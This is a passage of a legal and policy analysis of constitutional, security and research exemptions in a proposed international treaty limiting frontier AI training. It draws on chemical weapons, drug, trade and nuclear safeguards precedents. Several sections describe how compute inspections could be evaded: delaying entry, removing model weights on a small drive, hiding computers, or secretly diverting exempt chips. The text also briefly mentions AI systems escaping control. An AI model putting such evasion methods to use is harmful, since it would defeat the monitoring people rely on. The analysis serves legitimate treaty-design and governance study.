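States rarely meet this test. Nigeria tried in a border dispute with Cameroon, arguing that its head of state had signed a declaration in 1975 without the approval its constitution required. In 2002 the International Court of Justice accepted that such rules are fundamental, but held that a limit on a head of state's powers is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicized it. It also held that governments have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional law.

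None of the three clauses changes this test, since they determine what a party must do after it has validly joined. A constitutional exemption removes one duty and leaves the state in the treaty, whereas a successful plea under Article 46 normally invalidates its consent to the whole treaty.

Article 46 could matter for an AI agreement between presidents. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it would consider any agreement limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote. If a president promised China to limit military AI training without asking the Senate, senators might call the promise unconstitutional. China could reply that the violation was not obvious from abroad, because American presidents conclude most international agreements without a Senate vote. China would probably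 win that argument, and the United States would be bound by a promise that Congress might refuse to implement.

### What parties did with the constitutional wording

The negotiators of the 1988 drug convention disagreed over whether to limit the duties it imposed. Several delegates thought that restrictive wording would weaken one of the basic articles and that parties should instead be ready to change their laws (UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 1988). Others answered that some states' constitutions would prevent them from fully applying the article.

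The conference settled this by dividing the offences into two groups. Parties must punish trafficking and money laundering, with no constitutional exemption. The exemption applies to offences on which legal systems differ more, including conspiracy, publicly inciting others to use drugs, and possession for personal use. According to the United Nations commentary, some countries did not recognise conspiracy as a crime, and a broad incitement offence might have violated guarantees of free expression.

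Parties have used the exemption for both kinds of reason. In an article on Spanish cannabis clubs, Amber Marks of Queen Mary University of London explains that Spain relied on it when it declined to criminalize possession and cultivation for personal use. She places Spain within a growing body of constitutional law that treats obstacles to personal drug use as intrusions on privacy. The United States reportedly used the exemption to avoid punishing incitement, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from an online encyclopedia entry, Academic.ru's *United Nations Convention Against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances*, which quotes the drug policy researcher Cindy Fazey.

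Germany tested how broadly the wording could be interpreted. When it ratified in 1993, it declared that the basic concepts of its legal system "may be subject to change" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1993). About thirty years later, its government planned to legalise cannabis, including sales in licensed shops. The health ministry's outline of the plan, *Kabinettvorlage Eckpunktepapier Abgabe Cannabis* (Bundesgesundheitsministerium), conceded that international and European law left limited options. The government preferred to send the other parties a declaration of how it interpreted the conventions. *Völker- und europarechtliche Grenzen einer Cannabis-Legalisierung* (Wegener, 2024), a legal opinion published by the Bavarian health ministry, concluded that the plan contradicted the UN conventions almost entirely.

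The act that parliament passed in 2024 was narrower. Parliament's research service describes it as a package of laws with separate rules for recreational and medical cannabis (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2024). It allows adults to possess small amounts, grow a few plants and join non-profit growing clubs, but it doesn't allow ordinary shops to sell the drug. European law was a large part of the reason, so the UN convention was not the only cause. Still, the result roughly follows the distinction negotiators made in 1988, when they applied the exemption to personal use but not to sale. Canada, which legalised commercial sale in 2018, admitted that it was contravening the conventions.

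This record is better than one might expect from such vague wording, but the exemption is wide for the offences it covers. According to the commentary, a basic concept can come from statutes, judicial decisions or "ingrained practice". An AI treaty with the same words might excuse a country whose universities had always published their research freely, even if no court had ruled on the matter.

Article 20 of the 2003 UN Convention against Corruption covers illicit enrichment, a large increase in an official's assets that the official cannot reasonably explain. Each party "shall consider" making this a crime, "subject to its constitution and the fundamental principles of its legal system". Because parties only have to consider making it a crime, even a government with no constitutional difficulty can decide against doing so. An earlier treaty among American states required parties to create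 the offence but included a similar exemption, and Canada and the United States both joined while stating that they would not create it.

The objection to the offence is that it may force defendants to prove their innocence. Lithuania's constitutional court upheld such a law in 2017, but Ukraine's struck one down in 2019, although both constitutions presume defendants innocent. Parties with nearly the same constitutional principle can therefore have different duties because their judges interpret it differently.

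### How the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of almost any site in another party's territory, including undeclared sites. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. It must open the site as fully as it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property rights and searches.

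A party also may not use this exemption to conceal a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. If a country's courts bar inspectors from entering a locked room, for instance, its government might offer records or let the inspectors look in from the doorway. The drug conventions, by contrast, do not require an exempted party to do anything in place of the duty.

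American senators wanted more protection than this. Shortly before they voted, President Clinton (1997) announced a deal to require warrants for any involuntary search of an American business. The Senate then approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, the resolution contained 28 conditions, and five others that would have prevented ratification were removed. Clinton promised to implement the 28 conditions in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

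Condition 12 states that nothing in the convention requires or authorises action that the American constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". That wording makes the condition self-judging, since it leaves no role for the other parties or an international court. If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, Condition 28 requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A routine inspection of a declared site requires only an administrative warrant, which is easier to get. Condition 18 bars the government from sending samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the Senate reserved its right to attach them and urged American negotiators not to accept such bans in future.

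In the same resolution, the Senate expected strict compliance from every other party, measured "by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". Other governments could reasonably have asked whether that standard also applied to the United States.

The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* put these conditions into practice. An owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government then asks a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue one promptly if the government shows that the site is subject to inspection and that the inspectors chose it properly. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. If an inspector's actions cause a company to lose property, including trade secrets, the company can sue the U.S. government for compensation.

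The Act repeats the bar on sending samples abroad. Section 307 also lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility if he decides that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security, a power that was not in the Senate's conditions. Section 307 remains in the U.S. Code.

Only the warrant requirement has a clear basis in the constitution. No constitutional right prevents the government from sending a chemical sample to Switzerland. The convention already lets a state protect its secrets during an inspection by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms to open, and refusing the inspection goes well beyond these protections. Under Article 27, the United States would be in breach if a President used section 307 to refuse a proper challenge inspection, even though US law plainly allows this.

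According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the president's power to refuse an inspection and the bar on samples were meant to protect national security and confidential business information. Supporters of the convention answered that blocking a challenge inspection would violate the convention's basic premise, and that the convention would become less effective if other nations copied the American provisions. India is stricter with its own companies. Its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention states that every site subject to inspection must cooperate and that refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence.

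*Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) argued from a 1997 draft of the Act that the Justice Department would probably fail to meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements for warrants, and that this alone would make challenge inspections impractical. It also objected that the draft stopped courts from issuing orders to block unconstitutional inspections. Under the final Act, anyone subject to a search can challenge it in court, and such cases had priority for the first few years.

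Nobody knows whether they were right about the warrants, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first five years and apparently none has since. Routine inspections do take place in the United States, which suggests that owners' consent and administrative warrants work for sites a government has declared.

### *Bond v. United States*

The 1998 Act led to an unexpected constitutional dispute when federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, with using a chemical weapon. Bond had learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb.

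The Act's wording seemed to cover her. It counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the person intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or research. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault and that a treaty could not give it that power. But in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court had let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, even though its ordinary powers seemed insufficient.

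All nine justices ruled for Bond in 2014, but they disagreed about the reason. Six avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly shown that it intended the statute to cover purely local crimes, which the states normally prosecute. The other three thought the statute did cover her conduct and that Congress had exceeded its powers in applying it to her.

The majority also relied on the convention's implementation clause. Chief Justice Roberts read "constitutional processes" to include the division of power between the federal government and the states. The clause is usually read as letting a country choose how to implement the convention, without reducing its duty to do so. An American court can apparently treat it as a reason for the country to do less, though the other parties need not accept that interpretation.

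*Bond* is unlikely to stop Congress from regulating frontier training. Companies train these models on a national scale and sell them across state lines, so Congress can rely on its ordinary power over interstate commerce. The decision could matter more for small users. If a vague AI statute appeared to criminalize a student's experiment on a few chips, a court might read the statute narrowly. The treaty duty would not narrow with it, so the United States could breach the agreement without anyone having decided to.

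### A ban on publishing training methods

The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which supplied some of the thresholds in the previous section, would restrict research as well as compute. Under *Article VIII*, restricted research includes better methods for training frontier models and ways to train on widely available hardware. An international agency would decide which of this research to ban, and no party could assist or share banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. *Article IX* would have governments penalise violations and suggests monitoring where former AI researchers live and work.

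The First Amendment protects free speech in the United States, and a treaty cannot override it. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on signs criticising foreign governments near their embassies, although the United States had argued that international law required it to protect the dignity of embassies. A court would probably regard a ban on describing a training method as a restriction on the content of speech. The government would then have to show that it had a compelling reason for the ban and that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same end.

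The closest precedent is a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It settles little because the government abandoned the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled, according to the notes to the draft treaty. In 2010 the Court upheld a ban on teaching skills to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, but the ban applied only to people working with those groups. Courts might uphold a narrow ban on publishing instructions for a demonstrably dangerous system, but they would almost certainly strike down one that covered a university lecture on efficient training.

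If the agreement had only an implementation clause, the United States would have to stay out or expect to be in breach. A constitutional exemption would let it join without prohibiting publication, but would seriously weaken the research ban everywhere. Developers in Beijing and Paris could read a method published in California the same day, even if their own governments would have punished them for writing it. American researchers are also among the most likely to make the discoveries the ban was meant to contain.

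### An unannounced inspection of a data centre

Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections as one way to find hidden chips, and would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, but it does not always require evidence of a crime for a search. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a judge can issue a warrant for a workplace inspection if officials chose the site using a neutral plan. Officials can request the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

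Inspectors don't need a warrant for a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and firearm sales. Congress could license large data centres and try to add them to this group. But the Supreme Court has been reluctant to enlarge the group, and in 2015 it refused to include hotels, even though cities had long regulated them. Administrative warrants are therefore a safer basis for routine visits to licensed data centres.

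A suspected secret data centre is much harder to inspect. If American law followed the chemical weapons model, the government would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The evidence might be satellite images or an informant's report from a rival government, which might not want to reveal its sources to an American judge. A vague suspicion would not be enough for a warrant, even though challenge inspections may be meant to resolve such suspicions.

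The chemical weapons timetable would also be too slow. A government that used all of the 108 hours after 12 hours' notice would take five days to let inspectors in. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 69 hours, so the developer could finish a prohibited run and delete the records before the inspectors entered.

Chemical inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not inspect departing staff. Under the same rule, staff at a data centre could carry out a model's weights on a small drive. The inspected state may also log off its computers and cover them, which protects unrelated secrets at a chemical plant but would hide the evidence inspectors need at a data centre. The convention's limits on sample analysis would transfer better. A state may restrict the analysis to whether a sample contains a listed chemical, and an AI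 inspection could similarly report only whether a training run had exceeded the threshold.

### Chips that their owners may not use

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to move any large group of chips to a monitored facility and could no longer use them for frontier training. Whether the government owed the owners compensation would depend mainly on how much control it took over the chips.

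In 1942 the government ordered American gold mines to close to free miners and machinery for the war effort. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that they were owed no compensation because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. An order that let companies keep their chips but banned large training runs would be fairly similar. The companies could even earn money from the chips by running existing models. But in 2015 the Court required compensation when the government made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. If officials seized chips or took them into government custody, the owners would have a strong claim to compensation.

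This is the easiest of the three cases to reconcile with a treaty, because the constitution permits the taking if the owners are compensated. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, a million chips would cost about $31 billion. The 1998 Act already provides a procedure for such claims. But another of the Senate's 1997 conditions withheld money for certain treaty payments unless Congress approved it, so an AI treaty might depend on a yearly budget vote. A constitutional exemption would be the wrong solution because it might release the United States from idling any chips, when the government only needs permission to pay their owners.

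### The same duties in Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects many of the same interests differently. Article 1(3) binds the legislature, the executive and the judiciary to the basic rights "as directly applicable law" (translation in University of Siegen's *European and International Economic Law*, 2019). The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down statutes that violate them.

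Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law explicitly protects research and teaching, so a ban on publishing training methods would face a serious challenge there too. The court would ask whether the ban was a proportionate way to protect another constitutional interest, such as the right to life in Article 2. A well-supported ban might therefore be slightly more likely to survive than in the United States, but this is a guess, since nobody has brought such a case.

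Inspections would probably be easier. Under a 1971 decision of the constitutional court, officials may enter business premises during working hours without a judge's order if a statute permits it and the visit is proportionate. A search for something hidden normally requires such an order.

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations early is a close precedent for idle chips. The constitutional court held in 2016 that the closures were not an expropriation, but that two operators deserved some compensation for losses they could not have avoided. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the industry about €2.4 billion.

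An exemption for constitutional principles would release the German government from less of the inspection duty than it would the American government, and possibly from less of the publication ban. An exemption for domestic law would be much looser. In 2015 Germany's constitutional court held that parliament may pass a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty. Such a statute would normally put Germany in breach of the treaty, but a domestic-law exemption would permit it.

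### Ratification, rights and unequal duties

The best argument for constitutional exemptions is that some states could not honestly join without them. The convention's rule on searches gave American negotiators something to show the Senate, and the warrant deal helped win approval there by only seven votes. Nearly every state has joined the drug conventions, which have constitutional exemptions (DeCloedt 2022), though this does not prove that states joined because of the exemptions.

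Exemptions can also protect rights. *Standards for limitations on rights*, from the International Guidelines on Human Rights and Drug Policy, points out that the constitutional clauses in the drug treaties make national bills of rights relevant, along with tests similar to those of international human rights law. Such exemptions matter less in the United States, whose courts would strike down an unconstitutional implementing law anyway, than in the Netherlands, where courts may not review whether a treaty is constitutional and an exemption in the text could be a citizen's main protection.

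The objection to these exemptions is that parties who accept the same text take on different duties. The United States might have to tolerate research that China had to ban, and demand probable cause before an inspection that China had to allow immediately. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably refuse such terms. China could also invoke the exemption, and outsiders would find its claims hard to check. Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws for violating the constitution, and a committee of the legislature holds the power to interpret it. If that committee said the constitution barred foreign inspectors from a data centre, no independent court could overrule it.

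Constitutions also differ in how easily governments can change them. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of 38 states, but Hungary had amended its 2011 constitution fifteen times by 2025. A constitutional exemption gives a government that can rewrite its constitution at will nearly as much freedom as an exemption for domestic law.

These inequalities would be tolerable if the exemption covered only a duty that the other parties could do without, or if the exempt party had to supply the same information in another way, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for inspections. A ban on publishing is harder to replace, because nothing the exempt government does later can make a published method secret again. The American constitution is a smaller obstacle to inspections than it first appears, because Congress did not have to create the widest gaps in the 1998 Act, which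 are the president's power to refuse inspections and the bar on foreign laboratories.

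## Exemptions for national security, defence and research

The American president's power to refuse chemical weapons inspections has no basis in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but some other treaties contain exemptions for national security. Trade agreements commonly let a party set aside its duties to protect its security, and the rules on nuclear inspections let a country withdraw uranium from inspection for use in submarines. In an agreement on frontier AI, such an exemption could be broad, because armed forces also want the most capable systems. An exemption for research could be even broader, since a developer can describe almost any training run as research.

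### Purpose, actor and activity

Drafters can define an exemption by the purpose of an act, by who carries it out, or by the act itself. If a treaty exempted training by its purpose, such as "for national defence", an inspector could not tell an exempt run from any other by watching the chips process data, and would have to take the government's word for its intentions. Those intentions can also change, for example if an army orders a model for its analysts and later lets a company sell it. Article 3 of the European convention has these weaknesses because it exempts activities related to national security interests.

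An exemption for certain actors is easier to check if outsiders can recognise those actors. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, exempts warships from its rules on protecting the marine environment, and defines a warship by features such as external marks of nationality and a commissioned officer in command. An AI treaty could similarly exempt defence ministries that train models at their own declared sites. But ministries buy much of their technology from companies. If the exemption extended to contractors, any developer with a defence contract could claim it for its main commercial model.

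Outsiders can check an exemption for an activity, such as running a finished model, only if that activity leaves a distinctive trace. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Under their draft, any unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not need to know anyone's motives, and developers could not use their purpose as an excuse, but a medical project would be treated the same way as a reckless army's.

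### Article XXI of the GATT

The best-known security exemption is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the article and the main ruling on it. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Paragraph (c) covers duties under the UN Charter, such as sanctions.

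The words "which it considers" make this the standard example of a self-judging clause, but their scope is unclear. They may let a member judge only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential interests are. On the widest reading, the member also decides whether there is a war or an emergency, so no one else can review any part of its claim.

The American delegation, which proposed the wording in 1947, argued about this internally. One delegate thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let countries escape their duties by pleading national security. His side won a vote, and the delegation settled on a clause that would let a member judge whether its action was necessary, but not whether the other conditions were met. An American delegate then told the conference that an exception for any security measure "would permit anything under the sun".

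For about seventy years, no panel had to interpret the clause. Most governments that invoked its emergency provision did so during an armed conflict or an acute crisis. Sweden stretched the clause in 1975 by limiting shoe imports on the ground that it would need its own shoe factories in a war, but it withdrew most of the limits two years later. The Cato Institute attributes the long restraint to members' wish not to upset the balance between security and trade. Each government also knew that if it justified an ordinary tariff on security grounds, its trading partners could use the same justification against its exports.

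### Russia's detour and America's steel

In 2016 Ukraine complained that Russia was obstructing its exports to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia made trucks and trains detour through Belarus and banned some goods from crossing its territory. It argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because only Russia could judge its own security, and it did not defend the measures under the ordinary trade rules.

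The panel rejected that argument in April 2019. It reasoned that the circumstances listed in paragraph (b) limit a member's discretion, and could not do so if each member decided for itself whether they applied. A panel can therefore establish as a fact whether an emergency exists. An emergency may be an armed conflict, a latent one, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, but political or economic differences alone are not enough. A member may define its own essential security interests in good faith, but must explain them in more detail the further the situation is from war. Its measures must be a plausible way to protect those interests, but the member alone decides whether they are necessary.

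Russia still won, because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and the measures were plausibly connected to it. The panel found Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory", although Russia had described the emergency partly as a hypothetical question to avoid disclosing information. The panel also considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant. Weiler and colleagues record that both governments welcomed the ruling. The ruling limits abuse in peacetime, but a state close to war has to explain very little, even if it started the conflict.

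In 2018, the United States introduced tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in the name of national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and WTO panels ruled in their favour in December 2022. In China's case, the panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations (WTO, 2022).

The American government denies that panels may review such measures. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), a submission by the US trade representative's office, argues that states kept the right to protect their security when they joined the WTO and never agreed to legal review of it. After the rulings, USTR (2022) announced that the duties would stay. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States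 blocks appointments to it. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, a law firm's alert, concluded that this put the disputes on hold indefinitely. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused.

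In March 2026 the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposed an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, which would need the support of three quarters of the members. Under the proposal, as quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each member would decide for itself both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists, and a panel would only "note the invocation". American officials say their country has held this view for over 70 years, but its 1947 delegation voted against this wide reading.

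The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but had also pointed to a remedy. A country hurt by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint, which seeks compensation for a lost benefit without having to show that anyone broke the rules. The blog asks whether the Trump administration still accepts this remedy.

### The trade clause in an AI treaty

If an AI treaty copied paragraph (b), a party could exceed a training limit during a crisis. A military confrontation over Taiwan would probably count as heightened tension, and that is also when China and the United States would be most tempted to race. Paragraph (a) might do even more damage because it does not depend on any listed circumstance, so a government could refuse in peacetime to report where its chips are. Such a refusal is tolerable under a trade agreement because exporters notice when a tariff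 goes up, but reports and inspections may be the only way to learn about a training run.

Review by a panel would also come too late. Ukraine waited over two and a half years for its ruling and the steel exporters more than four, but a developer can finish a frontier training run in months. The remedy in the Biden proposal would not work either. A country that loses steel sales can raise tariffs to roughly restore the balance, but if a rival trains a dangerous model, an equivalent response would be to train another, which would add to the danger.

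Governments' restraint in using Article XXI may not carry over to an AI agreement either. Trade continues year after year, so a government that abuses the clause can expect retaliation. But a government that believed one large training run would give it a decisive lead might not care how others used the exemption afterwards.

### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The nuclear rules leave less to the state's own judgment. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material in peaceful activities. The treaty does not forbid submarine reactors, because they are military but not weapons. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025) attributes this gap mainly to Italy and Germany, which intervened on the point in the treaty negotiations of 1967 and 1968. A few years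 later, the two countries helped to put paragraph 14 into INFCIRC/153, the model for safeguards agreements.

Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to remove nuclear material from inspection must tell the IAEA and make clear that it will not use the material for weapons and that the military use breaks no promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The state and the agency then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn classified details about it.

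Canada considered nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but gave up the plan. In November 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* noted that no country had yet concluded an arrangement under this rule.

Australia is negotiating one because Britain and the United States are helping it to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under the 2021 AUKUS pact. In June 2026 the talks still concerned basic matters such as how to account for the material and inspect the new facilities, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). Australia promises that the IAEA will be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' life that nobody has diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden others. Inspectors already take environmental samples at relevant sites.

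Brazil is developing its own submarine, reactor and fuel. In a UN-published paper for the NPT's review conference, Brazil emphasizes that its safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" while a submarine uses nuclear material, which suggests that some form of safeguards would continue. Brazil opened talks on these procedures in December 2021 (IAEA, 2024) and has not finished them. South Korea became the third applicant in September 2026. It plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, well below weapon grade. A South Korean official expects Washington to withhold fuel if the country's talks with the IAEA go badly.

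The parties also disagree about who must approve an arrangement. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China wants the IAEA's board and all member states to decide on the Korean case, while the United States thinks the agency may negotiate on its own. On Australia, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) says the finished arrangement will go to the board for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the board may reject it.

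Rauf objects that paragraph 14 keeps the agency from knowing at all times where the material is, and that some submarines use weapon-grade fuel. A country could divert some of that fuel while inspectors were absent. Australia's promises are meant to address this risk, but nobody can judge them until the text of an arrangement is available.

### From uranium to chips

An AI treaty could contain a similar rule. A government would announce that it was withdrawing 100,000 chips from monitoring for thirty days, for example to run existing models on secret data, and would promise not to train frontier models on them. The other parties would know how many chips were withdrawn and when they were due back, which is far more than they would learn under Article XXI.

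Diverting exempt chips would be harder to detect than diverting submarine fuel. To remove fuel from a submarine's reactor, a navy would have to take the boat out of service and open the reactor, and used fuel contains isotopes that show how long it has burned. New software can switch a chip from running a model to training one, and the chip normally keeps no record of either. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations in thirty days, a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The other parties could calculate how much training was possible, but they could not tell whether any had taken place.

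The AI version would also serve different states. Paragraph 14 matters only to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers do not need it for their own submarines, because they never accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. The AI version would mainly serve the United States and China, which have the most chips to withdraw.

### Does a military exemption defeat a training limit?

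Opponents of a military exemption can argue that it would completely defeat a limit on frontier training. The same model can serve civilian and military users, its weights are easy to copy, and the largest states have the strongest security case for an exemption. A government could therefore train a frontier model under military authority and pass it to its companies, and the states best placed to do this would be the ones it is most important to restrain.

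The claim about shared use is right for general models, since a system that is good at finding software flaws can work for a bank or a military hacking unit. It is mostly wrong for specialised systems. A network that recognises submarines by their sound has few civilian customers and needs little compute, so exempting it would barely weaken the treaty. Armies could also adapt older models without an exemption, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement, with monitoring above 10²² FLOP.

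Copying is easy, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up only one terabyte. Armed forces might guard such a file better than a company would, which weakens the argument about theft. But they cannot reassure other parties about deliberate transfer, because a government could give the weights to its own industry, and outsiders would struggle to prove where a company's new model came from. If the danger is loss of control, the argument does not depend on copying, because a system can escape while its developer is still testing it.

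Under the 2019 ruling, a country in an armed conflict has the most obvious security claim, and many such countries are small. The United States and China stand out for their capacity to train frontier models, so a military exemption that would do little harm if Luxembourg used it could undo the limit if they did. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That estimate is old by now, but it illustrates how little a limit achieves if a close rival is exempt.

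With that correction, the argument succeeds against a training limit meant to prevent loss of control. It is much weaker against a treaty that only requires tests before public release. Such a treaty would keep most of its value if armies were exempt, because the public would not have access to their systems.

### Would a major power join without one?

The obvious objection is that no major power will sign a treaty that binds its armed forces in this way. The American position on Article XXI supports this objection, as does the Kyoto Protocol. In 1997, at American urging, states agreed under the Protocol not to count emissions from multinational military operations towards national limits.

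Major powers have nonetheless accepted treaties that restrict their own militaries. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for armies as well as everyone else. All three had earlier joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which permits only protective and other peaceful work with dangerous germs. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining, and the convention had no inspectors to find it. The major powers also considered the weapons they gave up to be of limited use, or thought they could replace them with nuclear weapons.

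Frontier AI is a harder case because both leading governments expect so much from it. The reply is therefore probably right for now, but it does not justify the exemption. Both countries would sign a training limit that let them exempt their largest projects, but it would restrain them very little. They might change their minds if they came to fear losing control of their own systems, since a military laboratory would then endanger the country it was supposed to protect. Miotti's proposed ban, which makes no exception for armies, would suit governments with that fear.

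Governments could also treat training and use separately, letting armies secretly use any model that a developer had trained within the limit. This would protect military plans and data without creating another route to frontier training, but it would not satisfy an army that wanted a stronger model than its rival's.

Voting rules can create an unwritten military exemption. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council approves challenge inspections, and it initially consists of the United States and China. Its proactive decisions require consensus, so on a plain reading either country could block an inspection of its own military sites. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and other intelligence, but these may not show what the chips inside a building are being used for.

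### Carve-outs for narrow AI and research

A treaty also needs to exempt harmless systems. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. Their restrictions on research exempt safe systems built for one application, such as self-driving cars. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar technique would treat it as evidence of forbidden research.

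The approved list is more useful than the carve-out, because inspectors can compare a run with a list of techniques, while a carve-out for "self-driving cars" depends on the developer's description of its purpose, which can be true but misleading. In 2024 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, presented a research model for driving built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. If a company could train a new general model because it would eventually steer cars, the carve-out would defeat the purpose of the rule. A narrow system can also be dangerous, such as one that only designs viruses, so the word "safe" in the draft matters as much as "application-specific".

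A general research exemption would be much looser. The European convention does not cover research until a system is available for use. Japan killed thousands of whales under scientific permits. In frontier AI, research and product development are often the same activity, because the training run that tests a new method also produces a model.

An exemption for safety research is the easiest to justify, since people may need to study powerful systems to learn how to control them. Miotti assigns this research to an international agency, which could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. But his ban on possession contains no exemption for the agency, so any country that hosted its laboratory would apparently have to prohibit the systems the agency was supposed to study.

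### One exempt laboratory

Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis had earlier proposed a way out of this difficulty. Their 2023 plan was for a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single secure laboratory supported by its member states. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Only the consortium would be allowed to exceed a set compute threshold. Miotti's draft treaty does not include the consortium.

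An exemption for the consortium alone is easy to police because it covers one actor at a known location. Any other training run above the threshold is a violation, whatever its purpose. The consortium would also end the race between its members, provided they trusted one another with the results.

The main objection to exempting an international consortium is that the danger does not depend on who builds the system. If nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable AI, an international laboratory would lose control of it just as a company or an army would. Governments will want to exceed the threshold for important projects of their own if it is low enough to exceed safely. If it is so high that exceeding it might be catastrophic, the consortium should not exceed it either. A ban that applies to everyone is also easier to defend to a general or a cancer researcher than one that exempts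 a single group.

The objection holds for a single attempt, but a consortium would reduce the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory building such a system has an independent 3% chance of losing control of it. Five rival laboratories then have a combined risk of about 14%, while an equally careful consortium has a risk of 3%. The consortium's risk could probably be lower still, because it would have no competitor to beat. But if the chance is 90%, reducing five builders to one makes almost no difference. The case for the consortium therefore depends on how well anyone understands the control problem when the consortium starts work.

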